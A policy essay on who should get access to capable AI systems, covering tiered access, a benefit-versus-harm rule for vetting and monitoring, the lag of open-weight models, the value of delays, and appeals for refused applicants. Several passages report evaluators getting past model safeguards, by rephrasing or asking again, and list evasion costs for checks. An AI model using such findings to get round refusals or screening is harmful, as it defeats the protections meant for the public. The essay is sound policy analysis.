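The framework doesn't specify where one approach ends and the next begins, so a developer whose model reaches level 4, the skill of a human expert, has to judge whether to manage access or deny it. The framework also uses capability as a stand-in for risk, because actual risk is hard to estimate. But a level 4 model adds little risk if criminals can already download another model at that level. The framework partly allows for this by suggesting wider access once open models are equally capable.

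*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* covers all fields. It first sorts AI systems into tiers, then decides who can use each one. Tier 1, for learning, allows anonymous use and open weights. Tier 2, for research and development, adds registration and identity checks as capability rises. Tier 3, for frontier systems, admits only vetted organizations and keeps the weights private.

A system's tier is the highest of the tiers given by four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the danger of the field where people use it, and an indicator that combines the developer's declared purpose with evidence of safety. A program that its developer describes as a school tutor would probably still be in Tier 3 if it can run for long periods with control over outside accounts, because a harmless purpose can't lower the tier set by the other measures. Under the model, independent bodies such as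 national AI safety institutes should certify the tiers, because nobody verifies the grades that developers give their own systems.

It also states the limit on access as a formula:

permitted access = the largest X for which R(X) ≤ R<sub>max</sub>

X runs from 0, where nobody has access, to 1, where anyone can download the system anonymously. R is the expected harm, which grows with X because broad access weakens the developer's control, and R<sub>max</sub> is the most harm a regulator will tolerate. The model includes no value for R<sub>max</sub> and no method for calculating R. Legitimate need and organizational responsibility are grounds for admission to Tier 3, but the model doesn't include a way to weigh them. The formula also omits benefits, so a system that designs medicines and one that writes advertisements would get the same access if they were equally dangerous.

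### Weighing benefit against harm

A rule that includes benefits is easy to write down. The gatekeeper should grant access when

expected benefit > probability of misuse × extra harm

The extra harm is the harm a malicious user could do with access minus the harm they could do without it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of misuse from the base rate and the checks the user has passed. Dividing the benefit by the extra harm gives the highest probability of misuse that a gatekeeper should accept. The table assumes that access is worth $2,000 to an honest user.

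| Extra harm from one malicious user | Highest acceptable probability of misuse |
| --- | --- |
| $10,000 (a small phishing fraud) | 1 in 5 |
| $10 million (a ransomware attack on a hospital group) | 1 in 5,000 |
| $1 trillion (a pandemic) | 1 in 500 million |

Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is malicious. The developer could let everyone use the first capability and close fraudsters' accounts when it found them, so monitoring would be the most useful criterion. For the second capability, the developer would need checks before access to ensure that at most one user in 5,000 is malicious.

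No check can establish that an ordinary applicant has less than a 1 in 500 million chance of misusing the third capability, so the developer should refuse it to nearly everyone. A vaccine institute might still qualify, because the public gains more from its work. If that gain is $20 million, the acceptable probability of misuse rises to 1 in 50,000. The developer might be able to confirm that an institute meets this limit by closely examining its staff, security and biosafety approvals.

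Money is a poor measure of irreversible harm. A bank can refund a fraud victim, but a hospital can't bring back a patient who died while its computers were down. Reversibility also affects how much a gatekeeper can learn from mistakes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that older high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, which is much harder if the first accident could be global. A developer can't responsibly tune a check on pathogen research by watching what it misses, as it could with a spam detector, so it has to rely more on evidence it can collect in advance.

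Granting access may be irreversible, since a company can close an account but can't recall model weights or, in most cases, chips. The same applicant should therefore face stricter vetting for a copy of a model than for an account.

The rule also applies to competition between states. In that case, the probability of misuse is the chance that a rival government will take the capability or direct its use, so a company's ownership matters more than its employees' records.

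One objection to the rule is that the benefit goes mostly to the user and the harm to strangers who never agreed to the risk. A gatekeeper could answer this by counting harm to outsiders more heavily, though it would have to choose the weight. The numbers are also guesses, which is a more practical objection. But the harms in the table differ by a factor of 100 million, so even a hundredfold error would not make the harm from a pandemic comparable to the harm from a phishing fraud. The rule helps much less when benefit and expected harm are close.

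AI companies have mostly avoided committing to such numbers. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover written commitments, and a company may be more careful in practice. But if a company's policy contains no limit, an outsider can't tell whether a refusal follows from it.

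### What a second check adds

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access to a capability and 100 of them are malicious. Vetting admits 90% of the honest applicants and 20% of the malicious ones. Monitoring then catches 80% of the malicious users who were admitted and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones.

Vetting refuses 9,990 honest people and lets in 20 malicious ones. Monitoring then catches 16 of those 20, leaving four with access, and wrongly flags about 90 of the 89,910 honest users. This calculation assumes the two checks are independent. If the malicious users who get past vetting are also better at hiding, monitoring might catch only 30% of them, and 14 would remain.

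| Checks | Malicious users left | Honest applicants refused | Honest users wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vetting only | 20 | 9,990 | 0 |
| Monitoring only | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Both, independent | 4 | 9,990 | 90 |
| Both, with skilled evaders | 14 | 9,990 | 90 |

Vetting causes 99% of the errors against honest people when the developer uses both checks. At $2,000 each, refusing 9,990 people costs about $20 million. Compared with monitoring alone, adding vetting stops 16 more malicious users, so it is worth the cost only if each of them would do more than about $1.25 million of extra harm. With skilled evaders, vetting stops only six more, and the figure rises to about $3.3 million. (This assumes that monitoring alone would still catch 80 of the 100.)

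But monitoring works only after people have access. If it catches independent offenders after they have done half their damage, vetting prevents as much harm as stopping 48 users outright, and pays for itself if each malicious user would cause about $420,000 of harm. Vetting is therefore justified largely by the harm it prevents before anyone would notice, so it suits fast or irreversible attacks.

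Vetting should also change how a developer treats a flag. Without vetting, 80 of the 180 flagged users are malicious, or 44%. After vetting, 16 of 106 are, or 15%, because fewer malicious users remain. A developer that automatically bans flagged users would be wrong much more often about those it has vetted, so it should call a vetted user before banning them.

How far the errors overlap in real programs is unknown. A state-sponsored group probably has the resources to set up a convincing front company and write careful prompts. But people who get past one check aren't always careful about the next. The Russian influence operators who got past OpenAI's location rule then used ChatGPT to write reports about their own work.

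A developer can reduce the overlap between checks by choosing ones that rely on different evidence. An applicant who hires someone with a genuine passport can get past both the document check and the selfie check, but not a call to the client whose network the applicant wants to test. Some checks also make others more accurate. For example, monitoring is more accurate when the developer has a list of agreed targets.

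### How the criteria compare

The next table lists the measurements closest to each criterion. They come from different systems and groups of people, so the percentages don't provide a ranking. "None" means no published measurement seems to exist.

| Criterion | What it measures | Accuracy | Who bears the errors | Cost of evasion | Speed of correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nationality and location | Which government can pressure the user | None | Emigrants, foreign staff, residents of listed countries | Resold access to Claude can cost a tenth of the official price | None in general; the June order lasted 18 days |
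| Ownership | Which government can give a company orders | None | Honest subsidiaries and their employees | None; one campaign used almost 25,000 false accounts | None |
| Vetting of organizations | Record, security and accountability | None for AI; in one experiment, 48% of replies from company-formation firms didn't ask for proper identification | New and small firms | None | None |
| Individual identity | Whether the applicant is a real, traceable person | One commercial system rejected 10.5% of genuine users; none for detecting malicious intent | People with unsupported documents, and some groups whose faces the software matches poorly | From $8 for a hired person, in 2022 | None |
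| Declared purpose | What the user will put in writing | None | People without an institution | Almost nothing if nobody checks | None |
| Screening of requests | How dangerous the words look | Fable 5's cyber classifiers flagged 407 of 410 exploit runs; reported false positive rate of about 5% | Penetration testers, virologists | About six hours for AISI's experts on one OpenAI model | Immediate if rephrasing works; Fable 5's broad biology block lasted from June to August |
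| Account monitoring | Behavior over time | In one simulation, caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations; none for live services | Researchers, heavy users, people with linked accounts | None | None |

The criteria that examine text have the best performance data because developers can test a classifier on stored conversations. Vetting programs are harder to evaluate because that requires information about people, including those who were turned away. This difference could lead developers to trust classifiers most, even though classifier test results don't show whether a penetration tester has permission to test a system.

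A developer could fill some of the gaps with records it already holds. It could pick 500 refused applications at random, have experienced reviewers investigate each one thoroughly, and publish how many applicants turned out to be legitimate. To find out how many malicious applicants get through, it would need testers who apply with invented companies and borrowed identities. The easiest gap to fill is how quickly mistakes are corrected, because any company that handles complaints can record how long each one takes.

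### How far behind open-weight models are

Any rule for a hosted model becomes less effective once people can download an equally capable one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding the first public closed model that matched an open model's overall score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it will keep growing until a better open model appears.

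The gap in cybersecurity seems to be wider. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The analysis predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so it may overstate the present gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. Kimi's weights became available about five months after Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same since July.

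Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the technical lead is longer than any of these estimates. But the estimates start at the closed model's release, which is when its customers can begin to benefit from the lead.

Using an open model isn't expensive either. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The safeguards were hardly an obstacle, since DeepSeek's model refused tasks only occasionally and AISI got around the refusals by asking again.

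Open models reduce the extra harm in the decision rule, because refusing a criminal a hosted model prevents very little once they can download an equally good one. Honest users can download it too, so refusing them also does less harm. But the checks still involve application forms, stored identity documents and wrongful bans, with hardly any benefit to justify them. A strict rule that made sense when a closed model was unmatched can therefore become a bad one within months.

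### Whether a short delay helps

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's case that a delay was worthwhile. It reports that about five months passed between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the arrival of an open model with similar abilities. Anthropic's selected partners used that time to find thousands of vulnerabilities. A flaw repaired before a capable open model arrives is no use to an attacker who later downloads that model.

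In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time once the model was available. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its own restrictions worked. AISI, which has no such commercial interest, also treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

By contrast, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that governments should put their effort into stronger defenses instead of arguing about who gets which model. Uren agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that nobody can now confine these abilities to well-meaning users.

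The two positions are closer than they look. A few months' delay is valuable only if defenders use it, and restricting access is one way to give them that time. Uren's argument is strongest against lasting restrictions and weaker against a head start of a few months, because attackers who won't get a capability until September can't use it in April.

The head start has to cover finding a flaw, writing the repair and getting it onto people's computers. A repair that takes weeks to reach users can show attackers where to look. Firefox's developers, for example, publish repairs to its source code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 used these repairs to work out what the flaws were and built working exploits against six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

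Z.ai tried a much shorter delay for the same model, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August and giving only selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify them. Two weeks may be enough to find serious flaws in a few important programs, but it is very little time to repair them and update millions of machines.

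The case for delay may be weaker in biology, where preparation can take longer. The new US rules on screening DNA orders don't take full effect until October 2027, and a six-month lead starting now would end before then. AISI also warns that the cyber estimates can't show how far behind open models are in biology. To justify a delay there, a developer would have to measure the biology gap separately and name the preparations it expects others to finish in time.

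### What recourse needs

In the invented example, 9,990 honest people lose access at the first check. Even a good program makes errors on this scale, so an access scheme needs a way to find and correct them.

The first step is to publish the criteria, so that applicants can learn which countries, documents and kinds of work qualify before they submit a passport. Anthropic already publishes a list of the evidence it wants from testing firms, but the US government still hasn't published its criteria for trusted partners. The criteria also need a log that explains each revision. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their safety commitments without a clear justification, and outsiders can't easily tell such a change from a sensible update if the company doesn't record and explain it.

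A refused applicant also needs a reason. A short category is usually enough, such as an ineligible country, an unreadable document, insufficient evidence of security work or suspicious use. An honest applicant can fix or contest the first three, and an attacker learns almost nothing new from them. For suspicious use, the developer could name the kind of activity and keep the detection method secret.

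An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision and who has the power to reverse it by a fixed deadline. Suppose that, of the applicants vetting refused, a third of the 9,990 honest ones and all 80 malicious ones appeal. At half an hour each, the 3,410 appeals would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one reviewer's working year. If the reviewer admits 80% of the honest appellants and 10% of the malicious ones, 2,664 honest people and eight malicious ones gain access. The number of malicious users left after independent monitoring rises from four to between five and six. That is a good trade for most capabilities, but not for one that could be used to start a pandemic.

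Restrictions should also expire unless the gatekeeper renews them with fresh evidence. The natural time to review a restriction on a capability is when an open-weight model gains that capability. The Diffusion Rule did something similar by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one. A refusal based on a person's short work history should lapse once that history is longer. Approvals also need an end date, because owners, staff and security change. Anthropic skipped such a review when it moved Project Glasswing's members into its highest tier, so old judgments now cover a more capable system.

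The last requirement is an outside audit. An auditor could examine random samples of approvals, refusals and bans, compare error rates by country and language, and check whether the company followed its own criteria. Few companies seem ready for this. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers a score of zero for internal audit, which is easier to arrange than an external one. But a company that matched the best score on each risk governance criterion would average 75%, while the median was 20%, so companies could make much of the improvement just by copying one another.

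Legal penalties could strengthen an audit. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. If companies had to include their access criteria in these frameworks, a refused applicant could point to a published commitment that the state can enforce. A government that chooses users itself needs a different auditor, such as a court or a legislative committee with access to the secret parts of the file. Courts may be too slow on their own, as they were for the June order.
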